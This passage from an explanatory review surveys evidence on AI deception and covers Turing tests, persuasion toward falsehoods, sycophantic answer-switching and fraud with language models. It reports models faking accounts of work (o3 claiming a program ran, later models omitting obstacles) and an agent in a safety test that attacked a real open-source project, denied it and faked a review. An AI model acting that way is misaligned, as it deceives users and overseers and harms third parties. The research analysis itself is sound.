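The researchers later repeated the test with newer models, and Greenberg reported the results in July 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro never admitted to being an AI. ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 did when the questioner called the deception unethical and told them to admit it. When the questioner only asked whether they were an AI or a bot, ChatGPT admitted it in fewer than half of the conversations and Claude never did.

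This asymmetry matters to a sceptical target, who can be nearly sure that a partner is a machine if it admits to being one, but learns almost nothing from a denial because honest partners also give one. The smooth explanation in the bank example is uninformative for the same reason.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, told Greenberg that the week-long study used a model from early 2025 that is no longer available. It said it now tests every new model for romance scams, and that Claude Opus 5 responded appropriately throughout 97% of simulated conversations. The researchers replied that this figure probably covers complete scams, including the investment pitch, rather than the friendly conversation that comes before it. Both results could be right, because a model might refuse to promote a fake investment but still claim to be human while making friends.

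### Questioners who expect a machine

In a Turing test, people judge whether they are talking to a human or a machine, so they are suspicious from the start. Alan Turing proposed the test to assess machine intelligence. In their 2024 review, Jones and Bergen argue that it is also a useful test of deception, because the machine has to make a questioner believe something false while the questioner tries to detect the deception.

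Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran an experiment on two separate groups of people. Each questioner talked for five minutes with another participant and a machine at the same time, then decided which was human. Questioners chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games and Llama 3.1 in 56% when the models were instructed to adopt a humanlike persona. They chose GPT-4o, which had no persona, in only 21% and ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, in 23%. According to UC San Diego's announcement, *AI can seem more human than real humans*, the results for the more successful models dropped sharply without the persona.

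Questioners correctly picked the real person as the human, rather than GPT-4.5, in only 27% of games. They would have been right about half of the time if they had noticed no difference, so they seem to have noticed one and misread it. Many made small talk about daily life and personal details, which is easy for a fluent model. Questioners were more accurate when they said something strange or tried to make the model abandon its role.

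Earlier experiments used a simpler version of the test, in which the questioner talked to one partner and decided whether it was human. *Who are you?* (2026) summarises the results. When GPT-4 used its best persona, questioners judged it to be human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people. They could tell GPT-4 from a human slightly better than chance, but their suspicion also led them to mistake a third of the humans for machines.

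These figures show how much a suspicious person's verdict is worth. If half of the partners are machines, a partner judged human really is human with a probability of

$$\frac{0.66}{0.66 + 0.497} \approx 57\%$$

and a partner judged to be a machine is one about 60% of the time. Five minutes of determined questioning moved the odds only a little from even.

The result is similar in a language with far less training text. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) predicted that a model would be worse at passing as human in Finnish. In 36 games, judges gave their opinion several times as the conversation went on. They were undecided in 24% of all 178 judgements, but in only three (8%) of the 36 final ones. Of the other 33 final judgements, 17 were correct and 16 were wrong.

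The Finnish model met the researchers' preset criterion for passing. But with only 36 games, the test could detect the judges' ability to tell humans from machines only if that ability was large. The score, which is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, was 0.03, with a 95% interval from about −0.30 to 0.36. Judges who were right twice as often as they were wrong would have a score inside that interval.

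These results contrast sharply with the texting study, where participants identified the machine in 20 of 22 cases (91%) after a week. In the 2025 Turing test, people picked the human correctly in 27% of games against GPT-4.5 after five minutes. In both studies, people knew when they answered that exactly one of their two partners was a machine. The texting participants had seen far more messages, including the model's memory lapses, and had the hint about trust. The models also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that a false identity becomes harder to keep up over time and that people can use the accumulated clues once they know to look for them.

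### Arguing for falsehoods

A model can also deceive people about a fact without hiding that it is an AI. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), participants were rewarded for correct answers in an online quiz. As they took it, they chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who had an incentive to persuade them, and this persuader argued for either the correct answer or a wrong one. Claude was more persuasive than the humans whether the answer it argued for was correct or wrong. It made participants more accurate when it argued for the correct answer and less accurate when it argued for a wrong one.

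An analysis of the messages suggests that Claude may have done better because it expressed more conviction. If so, participants were treating confidence as evidence, which is risky with a model because it faces no embarrassment for defending a wrong answer.

Experiments on conspiracy theories can be compared directly with the debunking experiments described earlier. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers told a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory. The model tried to do so in 97% to 98% of cases. When it argued for the theory, belief rose by 13.6 points on average (95% interval 12.2 to 15.1), about as much as belief fell when it argued against.

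The 13.6-point rise was a 25% increase, so participants must have started at about 54 points, close to the middle of a 100-point scale. The believers in the earlier debunking experiments started at about 80. Persuading someone who is undecided is different from strengthening or overturning a firm belief, so the result doesn't show that a model could persuade a confident sceptic that the Moon landing was fake.

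Although the averages were similar, the arguments for a conspiracy theory made many people believe in it slightly more, while the arguments against it led a smaller number to abandon it more completely. In an exploratory analysis, both effects spread to theories that the conversation had not mentioned. Someone who comes to think the authorities lied about one event may find it easier to believe they lied about another.

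The model sometimes deceived people even with its safeguards in place. In one published conversation, the ordinary version of GPT-4o made a hesitant participant nearly certain that aircraft spray chemicals on the public. A corrective conversation afterwards lowered the participant's belief to below its starting level.

These results complicate the prediction that scrutiny favours an honest persuader. Scrutiny helps an honest persuader only if the target can tell good evidence from bad, and a participant in a short chat may not know whether a technical claim about aircraft exhaust is true.

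In the Google DeepMind experiments described earlier, Akbulut and colleagues measured how often the model tried to manipulate people separately from how well it succeeded. More frequent manipulation did not consistently change beliefs or behaviour more. A model that often appeals to fear or guilt may therefore have less effect than one that rarely does. Learning to spot such appeals may give targets only limited protection, because a misleading reply can be calm, polite and full of facts.

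### Whether suspicion or a warning helped

The best test of the effect of suspicion would warn a random subset of participants about the deception, but these studies mainly compared persuaders, instructions or directions of argument. Most of the evidence about suspicion therefore comes from results that the researchers obtained for other reasons.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Claude's advantage shrank as participants had more conversations with it, whereas human persuaders remained equally effective. Participants may have become wary after following bad advice, though general wariness should have weakened the human persuaders too. Perhaps they learned to recognise something about the model's style, or grew tired of its confidence. This would fit the persuasion knowledge model, in which a tactic loses force as people become familiar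 with it. If familiarity did weaken Claude's influence, a study of a single conversation overstates how much a model influences people who talk to it every day.

Telling people that they are talking to an AI may affect how close they feel to it more than how much it persuades them. *Deceptive AI interactions can feel more deep and genuine* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which AI created more emotional closeness than humans did during deep conversations, provided that participants believed it was a person. Participants felt less close when they knew their partner was a machine. In the debunking experiments described earlier, by contrast, it made little difference whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert.

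A clear label might therefore do more against a romance-baiting scam than against a false claim about a vaccine. But the study Dolan describes measured closeness, and someone who feels less close to a partner may still do what they ask.

The corrected conversation about aircraft chemicals suggests that correcting false claims is another remedy. Unlike a warning to be careful, a correction gives people facts they can use to judge the claim. Because it comes after the deception, it can repair a false belief but cannot recover money that someone has already sent.

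Gressel and colleagues could adapt their design to test the effects of both suspicion and checking. They could tell half of the participants on the first day that one partner might be a machine, and let half of each group ask for a live voice call with a partner. If the call made a difference but the warning alone did not, that would suggest people need a way to check their suspicions more than they need a warning.

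## Tests of how models defend their own false statements

In the previous section's experiments, researchers told models what to argue for or whom to impersonate. Models also make false statements that nobody asked for, about the world or their own work. Suppose the shop's assistant writes that the heat-pump dryer works in rooms as cold as 2 °C, and the customer replies that she thinks the limit is 10 °C. The assistant should correct itself if she is right, and otherwise keep its answer and tell her where the manual gives the figure.

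A model can fail by giving way to a wrong challenge or by defending a false statement. Testing for only one of these failures can mislead, because a model could avoid the first by never changing its answer or the second by always apologising.

### Giving way to a wrong challenge

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, includes giving up a correct answer when the user disputes it. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, measured how the form of the user's challenge affects this. They gave eight models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and three versions of Llama, multiple-choice questions from five test sets. Each model reasoned step by step before answering.

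When two models disagreed, the researchers challenged one with the other's answer. The challenged model had been right in about half of the cases. In the rest, the challenge always supplied the correct answer. If $R_i$ is the model's initial answer, $R_r$ the answer in the challenge and $R_f$ the model's final answer, the three measures are

$$F = P(R_f = R_r), \quad F_c = P(R_f = R_r \mid R_i \text{ correct}), \quad F_i = P(R_f = R_r \mid R_i \text{ incorrect})$$

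$F$ counts every switch to the challenger's answer, including the useful ones. $F_c$ measures how often a model gives up a correct answer for a wrong one, and $F_i$ measures how often it accepts a valid correction. The table gives averages across the eight models.

| How the model met the other answer | All cases ($F$) | Model was right ($F_c$) | Model was wrong ($F_i$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User: "The answer should be C" | 84.5% | 75.7% | 92.9% |
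| User gives a full argument in formal wording | 56.1% | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| User: "Are you sure? I think the answer is C" | 53.8% | 42.5% | 64.5% |
| User briefly says where the model's argument went wrong | 48.6% | 38.1% | 58.8% |
| Model judges both answers side by side | 43.6% | 31.1% | 55.7% |
| User gives half of the argument in formal wording | 43.3% | 34.3% | 51.9% |
| User gives only the answer in formal wording | 24.1% | 16.4% | 31.7% |

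Seven of the eight models accepted a full counterargument more often when a user presented it than when they judged the two answers side by side, though the difference for DeepSeek-V3 could be due to chance. The eighth, GPT-4o mini, accepted it more often in the side-by-side comparison.

The blunt "The answer should be C" worked better than a full argument, and it worked more than three times as often as the same bare answer in formal wording. Confidence may not explain all of the difference, because the formal version also asked the model to consider its own earlier analysis, while the blunt one could be read as an instruction or as a correction from someone with the answer key. A better test would keep the request the same and vary only how sure the user sounds.

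The quality of the argument still mattered. Another model gave 319 of the full arguments a score out of 25. When models changed their answers, the user's argument scored on average 0.9 points higher than their own, and when they did not, it scored 2.6 points lower. Models were also more likely to give up wrong answers than right ones in every condition.

Even so, a user learns little when a model gives way to her. If the model is equally likely to have been right or wrong at first, the probability that it was wrong, given that it adopted her answer, is

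$$\frac{F_i}{F_i + F_c} = \frac{92.9}{92.9 + 75.7} \approx 55\%$$

for the blunt challenge, barely better than a coin toss. For the side-by-side judgement it is 64%. Kim and Khashabi therefore suggest that users who want to correct a model start a new session and ask it to evaluate the competing answers. For the dryer, the customer would do better still to open the manual.

The models rarely apologised when they changed their answers. Kim and Khashabi report that the models distorted or dropped their original reasoning to fit the user's answer. A model that gives in can therefore create a new falsehood, because it presents the user with a confident argument for her own mistake.

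The models also varied widely around the averages. When asked "Are you sure?", GPT-4.1 gave up 10% of its correct answers and Llama 3.3 gave up 89%. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones have improved by their developers' measures. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (its report on how it tested the model) describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6, with a caveat about discouraging "wet blanket" replies. But testers of Opus 4.7 still saw "sycophantic agreement under pushback", according to Mashable's *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026).

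Developers also test whether a model corrects a false assumption in the user's question, such as when the user asks why an event happened that never did. Mashable reports that Opus 4.7 rejected such premises 77.2% of the time. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, gives a figure of 80.0% for that model. These tests are in one respect easier to pass than a challenge in mid-conversation, because the model has not yet given an answer for the user to object to.

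### Accounts of work that never happened

Users usually see only the result of a model's work, so its account of that work is harder to check than a false statement about the world, which they can often check in a book.

In April 2025, the research laboratory Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, a study of an OpenAI reasoning model. The model often claimed to have taken actions that it could not have taken, and defended the claims when users questioned them. In one conversation, a user asked for a large random prime number. The model could not run code in these tests, but it said it had used a program to generate and check the number. When the user pointed out that the number was not prime, the model said it had copied the number incorrectly. The user then asked for the original number, and the model said it had closed the program and lost the number.

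These replies admit the error and reassure the user about its cause, but still claim that a program ran. The user had found the error by checking for herself whether the number was prime. The model then gave an explanation she could not check, because nobody can inspect a program that has closed. Human liars do this too, but the exchange alone does not show that o3 was trying to avoid discovery. An excuse about a lost file is also a likely continuation of a conversation in which someone has promised a file and cannot produce it.

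The evidence of what information a model had is clearer for o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI model. The Verge's *OpenAI’s new model is better at reasoning and, occasionally, deceiving* describes a test in which researchers asked o1-preview for a brownie recipe with online references. The model's reasoning included the fact that it could not open web addresses, but its reply did not mention this, so in this case at least, the false impression did not come from a lack of information about the limitation.

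### Developers' honesty tests

Researchers need to know what a model would say without pressure before they can tell whether it is lying or mistaken. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) introduced more than 1,500 cases to test this. Each test first elicits the model's belief about a fact, then gives the model a reason to say otherwise, and checks whether its statement contradicts the belief. A model that repeats a falsehood it believes is inaccurate, but MASK does not count it as lying. Among 30 widely used models, even the most advanced readily lied under pressure. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that Claude Mythos Preview later scored 95.4% on the test.

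A high MASK score does not rule out false claims about a model's own work, which involve no belief about an outside fact. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two tests of how models describe their work. One gave models coding tasks chosen to elicit false reports, for example that they had verified something or were still working in the background. The other gave them a task that needed a web search when the search tool was unavailable, and counted how often the final message did not say so. The table compares each newer model with an older one at maximum reasoning effort.

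| Newer model | Older model | False reports on coding: older model's rate | Silence about the missing search tool: older model's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 times as high | 10 times as high |
| GPT-6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | Nearly 8 times as high | Nearly 16 times as high |
| GPT-6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Luna | Over 3 times as high | Nearly 3 times as high |

The rows for Sol and Luna come from slightly updated versions of the tests. These ratios show improvement but not how common the failure is, since a fourfold drop could be from 40% to 10% or from 4% to 1%. OpenAI also ran the tests without the standing instructions against deception that its products include, and it warns that rates on such tasks do not reflect ordinary use.

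Results from more typical work were less dramatic. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final turn for each. A monitoring model flagged minor misbehaviour in 13.6% of Astra's turns and 19.5% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The flags cover many kinds of conduct besides deception, but OpenAI names overstated confidence and exaggerated success as typical minor cases. Deception and concealed uncertainty were both less frequent in Astra's turns.

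Neither coding test asked the model to defend its report. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, came closer in its work for the same system card. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When people asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims or withheld corrections. A model may be more careful when its reasoning mentions a possible test. Astra's reasoning did so in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it was set to do, which is partly why Apollo does not find the low rate very reassuring.

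In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short partly in "how it communicates back to the user about the type of work it's done". Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that it misinformed testers about actions it had and had not taken. These reports give no rates and do not mention whether testers disputed the model's account, so they are evidence of false reporting rather than of how the model responds to doubt.

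The same month, OpenAI disclosed six further cases of models acting against their instructions during training or evaluation. Colliander (2026) says in *Avslöjandet*, a Swedish news report, that models had made up figures and hidden mistakes. The problem was subtler in the later models GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI found similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" (quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's commentary on their system card). A report that omits a known obstacle may deceive the person who relies on it without containing a false sentence, and she has less reason to question it because nothing in it looks wrong.

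### Training a model to confess

*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* describes a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI fine-tuned to confess when it had broken the rules. The paper gives results from five tests for hallucination (confidently stating something made up).

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The four figures add up to 95.3%, so they do not cover every answer. Among the answers they do cover, the model admitted 93% of its hallucinations, but it also confessed to a hallucination in 21% of the answers that had none. About 22% of its confessions were false. This is the same trade-off between the two failures, since a model that readily admits mistakes will sometimes admit mistakes it has not made, and a user who believes every confession will discard some good answers.

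Confession also cannot help with errors the model does not recognise. For example, an assistant that has learned the wrong temperature for the dryer may repeat it sincerely, to the extent that a model can be sincere.

### Four explanations

Researchers and developers have offered several reasons why a model might mislead a user who doubts it. The explanations make different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
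|---|---|---|
| Training rewards agreement | The model gives up true statements under pressure and accepts whatever a question assumes | The model defends a falsehood against a user who plainly disagrees |
| Training rewards apparent success | False reports concentrate on work that graders in training could not check | False reports are just as common for work that graders did check |
| The model has lost its earlier reasoning | False accounts appear in later turns and become rarer if the reasoning is restored | Restoring the reasoning makes no difference |
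| Strategic deception | False statements depend on whether honesty or deceit serves the model's instructions or rewards | The same false statements appear whatever the instructions and rewards favour |

A tendency to agree with users explains Kim and Khashabi's results well. People tend to like being told they are right, so training on their ratings can teach a model to agree with them. This tendency seems a poor explanation for o3's excuses, because o3 could have agreed with the suspicious user by admitting that no program had ever run. It may still explain part of such conversations. A user who asks which program the model used is assuming that there was one, and a model that goes along with false premises will name one.

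Rewards for apparent success could explain false reports of work more directly. If a grader sees only the final message, a model may be rewarded as much for saying "I ran the tests and they passed" as for running the tests. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at finishing tasks, while its explanations of what it had done became less reliable. This fits the explanation, since pressure to finish could cause both changes. But other changes in training could too, and OpenAI was still looking for the cause.

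Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, measured reward hacking in the later models. Reward hacking is when a model exploits gaps in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios, compared with 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Yet GPT-6.2 Astra is also one of the models that OpenAI found more likely to leave obstacles out of their reports. If both findings hold, a model can do its tasks honestly and still report on them badly, so a low rate of reward hacking, including that of Opus 5.5, is not a substitute for testing what the model tells the user.

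Among other explanations for o3's behaviour, Transluce proposed a more mechanical one, that the model loses access to its earlier reasoning. Some systems remove a model's written reasoning from the conversation before the next turn and keep only its replies. When the user asks how the model found its prime number, it has to reconstruct an answer from the visible text, which mentions a program. An honest reply would be that it can no longer tell, but such replies may be rare in training data because people who describe how they did something can usually remember doing it.

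Lost reasoning can explain why a model elaborates on a false claim, but not why it made the claim when its reasoning was still available. A model can also give a misleading account without losing its reasoning. Kim and Khashabi's models could still read the reasoning they had written in their first answers, and they distorted it anyway. The direct test would be to ask the same model the same question about its work, with its earlier reasoning restored in half of the conversations. Restoring the reasoning would be easy, at least for the developer.

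### When a false reassurance suggests intent

Apollo's control runs, which changed the model's instructions, offer a partial test for strategic deception. When the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm the models whose welfare the task concerned, Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs. The earlier rate of 0.17% would have produced about 34. The model was therefore able to label the data correctly, and the explanation changed its behaviour. But the explanation may have made the task seem more important and the model more careful. To distinguish greater care from strategic deception, researchers could compare the explanation with a warning that stressed accuracy equally but gave the model no reason to prefer one outcome.

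In related work, Anthropic tested ways of drawing out the truth from models that state things they believe to be false. Prompts that encourage honesty and fine-tuning on general examples of not deceiving were among the most effective. If a model corrects its statement when simply asked to be honest, it had the correct information all along, so ignorance doesn't explain the false statement. The correction could still be sycophantic, since the model may be giving the questioner the confession they seem to want. Asking for honesty after true statements too would show how often the prompt produces a false confession.

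Researchers can also examine the model's internal activity. *Section 4a*, another summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports that while the model broke rules, this activity often contained representations of concealment, even when its written reasoning showed no sign of them. This is stronger evidence of deception than a smooth excuse, but a model can represent concealment without the representation influencing what it says, just as a person can notice that a remark is misleading but make it for another reason. Suppressing the representation and checking whether the false statement disappears would help to show whether the representation influenced it.

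None of this evidence shows that o3 intended to deceive the user with its story about the prime number. The story was deceptive if the user believed it and her belief helped the model appear successful, but it could have come from a plan, a habit that training had rewarded, or an attempt to make sense of an earlier false claim. In each case, the user's best response is to ask for something she can test, such as the program itself, and run it.

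### Whether an assigned aim makes a model hold its ground

Some results suggest that models defend their statements more firmly when they have an aim than when they only answer questions. In Gressel and colleagues' original test, models instructed to pose as human never admitted to being AI, whereas Kim and Khashabi's models, which had no side to defend, abandoned many correct answers in response to a single sentence. But an aim does not always have this effect. In Squire's furniture simulation, several sellers responded to a buyer's doubts by dropping their demand for the advance payment they had been instructed to collect.

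These studies used different models, claims and challenges, so the comparison cannot isolate the aim. An experiment could do so by giving one model a set of true and false statements that it had already made, assigning it an aim in half of the conversations, such as selling the dryer, and using the same challenge throughout. Let $h$ be the share of statements that the model keeps. The effect of the aim on false statements, beyond its effect on true ones, is

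$$\Delta = (h_{\text{false, aim}} - h_{\text{false, no aim}}) - (h_{\text{true, aim}} - h_{\text{true, no aim}})$$

If the aim raised the share of false statements that the model keeps from 40% to 70%, and the share of true ones from 60% to 90%, $\Delta$ would be zero, and the aim would have made the model keep more of its statements in general. If the share of false statements rose as before but the share of true ones stayed at 60%, $\Delta$ would be 30 percentage points, and the aim would have made the model defend falsehoods in particular. Only the second result would suggest that the model treats false statements differently because they serve the sale. The false statements would have to help the sale, and the true ones would have to matter to it equally, or the experiment would measure the effect of relevance to the sale instead.

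## Reports from fraud and other real use

Unlike the persuaders in the experiments so far, fraudsters can choose which targets to keep talking to. They also don't publish their results, so researchers depend on people who have left scam operations, companies that detect misuse of their models, and the few recorded conversations.

### Interviews with people from scam compounds

Gressel and colleagues, who also ran the week-long texting experiment, interviewed 145 insiders from romance-baiting operations in Southeast Asia and five victims between 2022 and 2025. Of the insiders, 115 had done low-level scam work, most of them survivors of human trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found interviewees through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, and took notes instead of recording for safety reasons.

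The scams have three stages. Workers send casual first messages, spend weeks or months winning the trust of people who answer, and then hand them to senior staff, who steer them into a fake investment. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% worked on the first two stages.

Some of the preparation prevents doubts. One survivor had posed as a successful woman in the beauty industry because most men would not ask for details about that work. Most insiders interviewed since 2024 said scammers routinely use fake images or voices, including short face-swapped video calls, for targets who want to see the person they are writing to. A video call is therefore a weaker check than it seems.

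The researchers began asking about language models in late 2024, and all 34 insiders they interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT daily. Workers used it to polish their wording, translate, and draft replies from a pasted chat history. The last use matters most for sceptical targets, because when a target voices a doubt, the worker can paste in the conversation and get a reply fitted to that doubt. The adaptation that interpersonal deception theory describes therefore no longer requires much skill.

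No insider reported that a model ran the whole trust-building stage or an entire scam. Fewer than 35% described pilot projects, such as one worker using a model to hold several chats at once. Insiders said the main barrier was cost, because forced labour was still cheaper than access to a model.

The interviews are good evidence that ChatGPT was in common use where these 34 people worked, but they cannot establish a rate for the whole industry or show that the model increased the industry's income. The 34 were not a random sample of scam workers, and former colleagues from one compound would describe the same routine. In a random sample of that size, a unanimous answer would mean that at least 90% of scam workers probably used ChatGPT daily. If the 34 came from only ten operations, the lower limit would be about 69% of operations, and even that assumes the ten were a random sample.

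### What happens to persistent doubters

One of the five victims said, "I fell into the trap gradually." The victim recalled first turning down an investment as too risky. The scammer praised the victim's caution and apologised for any discomfort. He then asked for help managing his own account and said that the victim could decide how much to invest. After that, he talked about a shared future.

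In this real fraud, the scammer followed the pattern of acknowledging, reassuring and redirecting. Nothing he said was relevant to whether the investment was sound. His new request was easier to accept than the one the victim had refused, and it left the choice open, which reactance theory predicts will lower resistance. One recollection can't show which part of the reply made the difference, and it is unknown whether a model drafted any of it.

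According to the insiders, workers looked for people who were lonely, responsive and not very sceptical. They dropped those with persistent doubts, along with those who had little money or rarely replied.

A fraudster who drops people who keep raising doubts gets a higher success rate, even if the replies are no more persuasive. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people answer a first message. Of these, 800 keep raising doubts, and 1% of them would eventually pay. The other 200 raise few doubts, and 20% of them would pay. The success rate is 4.8% if the fraudster pursues all 1,000 people and 20% if the fraudster pursues only the 200.

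| Whom the fraudster pursues | Targets | Victims | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who answers | 1,000 | 48 | 4.8% |
| Only those with few doubts | 200 | 40 | 20% |

The success rate quadruples even though the fraudster has eight fewer victims. A high success rate among people who reach the final stage is therefore very weak evidence of how well reassurance works on sceptics, most of whom never get that far.

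Cost also affects whether a fraudster drops a doubter. If each victim in the example loses $10,000, each doubter is worth $100 to the fraudster on average. Weeks of conversation with a human worker might cost more than that, while a model might do the same work for a few dollars. Fraudsters using models could therefore afford to pursue sceptics for much longer, even if the models were no more persuasive than the workers they replaced.

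Senior staff still handle the final stage. Insiders said that it requires improvising and answering resistance live, and that a mistake could waste weeks of work. The target often sees early gains on the fake platform and can even withdraw some money. The fraudsters pay out this small sum to get a larger one, so a withdrawal is not the independent check of the platform that it appears to be. Because people handle this stage, the interviews provide little evidence of how a model would answer a target who hesitates to invest her savings.

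### Threat reports from OpenAI and Anthropic

Developers sometimes publish reports on misuse they have found and stopped. In February 2025, OpenAI described banning a group of accounts, apparently connected to Cambodia, that had used ChatGPT to translate and write messages for romance-baiting scams. Its June 2025 report covered a fake job scheme that sent offers in several languages. Anthropic's August 2025 threat report described a Telegram bot that offered Claude, among other models, to people running romance scams. The bot had more than 10,000 monthly users, and its makers advertised Claude for its emotional intelligence. In February 2026, OpenAI reported on a dating scam aimed at men in Indonesia.

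These reports support what the insiders said about translation and drafting, and they are based on what developers saw in user accounts rather than on interviews with workers. They are much weaker evidence that the fraud succeeds. A developer can see what a fraudster asked its model to write, but the conversation with the target usually takes place on another company's service, so the developer may never learn whether the target doubted the message, answered it or paid. It also cannot see what fraudsters do with a competitor's model or with one that runs on their own computers.

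The number of bans also depends on how hard a company looks for fraud, so a rise from one report to the next could mean more fraud or better detection. Even the figure of 10,000 users for the Telegram bot may include people who never deceived anyone.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to commit them. Asking a model that the scammer doesn't control is a kind of independent check, though it is limited by the details the target supplies. The ratio doesn't show that ChatGPT prevents more harm than it causes, because it compares numbers of uses, and a scammer can use ChatGPT once to translate a message and then send it to thousands of people.

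### Scammers who doubt their targets

Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues (2025), in *Victim as a Service*, studied real scammers by using a system called CHATTERBOX, in which a language model posed as the victim. The model played 37 invented people with accounts on the social networks Truth Social and Bluesky, and waited for strangers to write. In seven weeks in the summer of 2025, 4,725 scammer accounts made contact, and the researchers engaged with 568 of them.

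In these conversations, the scammer was the sceptical target and doubted whether the victim was genuine. Most conversations contained questions that tested this, some as direct as "are you a real person?" The scammer asked for a selfie in 20.1% of conversations. CHATTERBOX had synthetic photographs ready but could send them only on WhatsApp, where it met 83.7% of the requests. On other platforms, the model made excuses, such as that the upload kept failing.

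The conversations lasted an average of 7.8 days and 44.3 messages. The longest lasted 46.3 days, and the highest message count was 487, possibly from the same conversation. These figures exclude conversations of fewer than ten turns, so they omit any that a scammer quickly abandoned out of suspicion.

Spokoyny and colleagues don't report which challenges ended conversations. Some conversations ended for reasons unrelated to suspicion. The researchers broke off one after 28 days, and CHATTERBOX stopped others when a scammer asked to move to a WhatsApp account he was already using to talk to another invented victim. CHATTERBOX never wrote again after a scammer fell silent, so the researchers didn't learn why he had left.

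The records could answer part of the question. Scammers received a photograph in about 47% of the conversations where they asked for a selfie, and an excuse or nothing in the rest. If those who received an excuse left sooner than those who received a photograph, that would suggest that a failed challenge ends conversations. The comparison would have to stay within one platform, because conversations that moved to WhatsApp were much longer anyway (a median of 55 to 73 messages, compared with 19 to 21 for the others).

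The model also had help from a person, who approved the first ten interactions with each scammer, and every photograph and change of platform. The study shows that a supervised model can hold the attention of experienced deceivers for weeks, but not that they believed the victim was real. A scammer who thinks his target is probably fake may still continue if a few more messages take him little effort and a real victim would bring in thousands.

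The transcripts also provide a check on the simulated scams of Yuan and colleagues described earlier. The table compares the share of conversations in which similar tactics appeared.

| Tactic | Simulated scammers (English) | Real scammers in CHATTERBOX |
|---|---|---|
| Building rapport | 20% | 96% |
| Creating urgency | 78% | 7% |
| Offering favours or small rewards | 56% | 8% |
| Exploiting earlier commitments | 40% | 12% |
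| Invoking authority | 18% | 13% |
| Asking to move to another channel | 84% | 63% |

Part of the difference arises because the simulation included police impersonation and other urgent scams, which Spokoyny and colleagues deliberately excluded. The two teams also defined and counted the tactics differently. Even so, a target watching for pressure and threats would have found little of either in the real conversations.

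Some of the real scammers brought up fraud themselves, complaining about fake investors or gift-card scams and asking whether the victim had encountered any. Spokoyny and colleagues interpret this as a way to make later requests seem less suspicious. The tactic resembles a two-sided message, except that the scammer poses as a fellow victim with the same worry. The study did not measure whether it worked.

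Running the model for a month cost $72.61. That excludes the phones and the people who supervised the conversations, but it suggests that the cost barrier the insiders described may not last. One scammer apparently used a model too, since he sent the victim a request in Chinese to improve a sentence.

### An agent and an open-source maintainer

In the cases so far, a person had decided to deceive someone. In July 2026, a model did so without being told to, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI had asked AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own using software tools) to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. To measure the models' full abilities, it gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

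AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It had wrongly concluded that the project would give it a way into the simulated network. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* explains that the developer's email address used a domain name the agent had already seen in the test environment.

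A student with no connection to the test noticed the code and publicly warned the maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. The agent, writing under a false name, denied any wrongdoing. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, it then replaced the code with a new malicious version, claimed to have fixed an accidental mistake, and kept urging the maintainer to accept the change. The agent had conceded part of the objection but offered only its own word that the problem was fixed.

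The agent then used false accounts to fake an independent code review. According to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*, one account claimed to have reviewed the code and found no malware, and another thanked the first for the independent review.

Bayes' rule shows why such a review should count for nothing. Suppose that a reader gives a 50% chance that the code is malicious, and that a genuine reviewer would approve 20% of malicious changes and 95% of harmless ones. A genuine approval would lower the chance to

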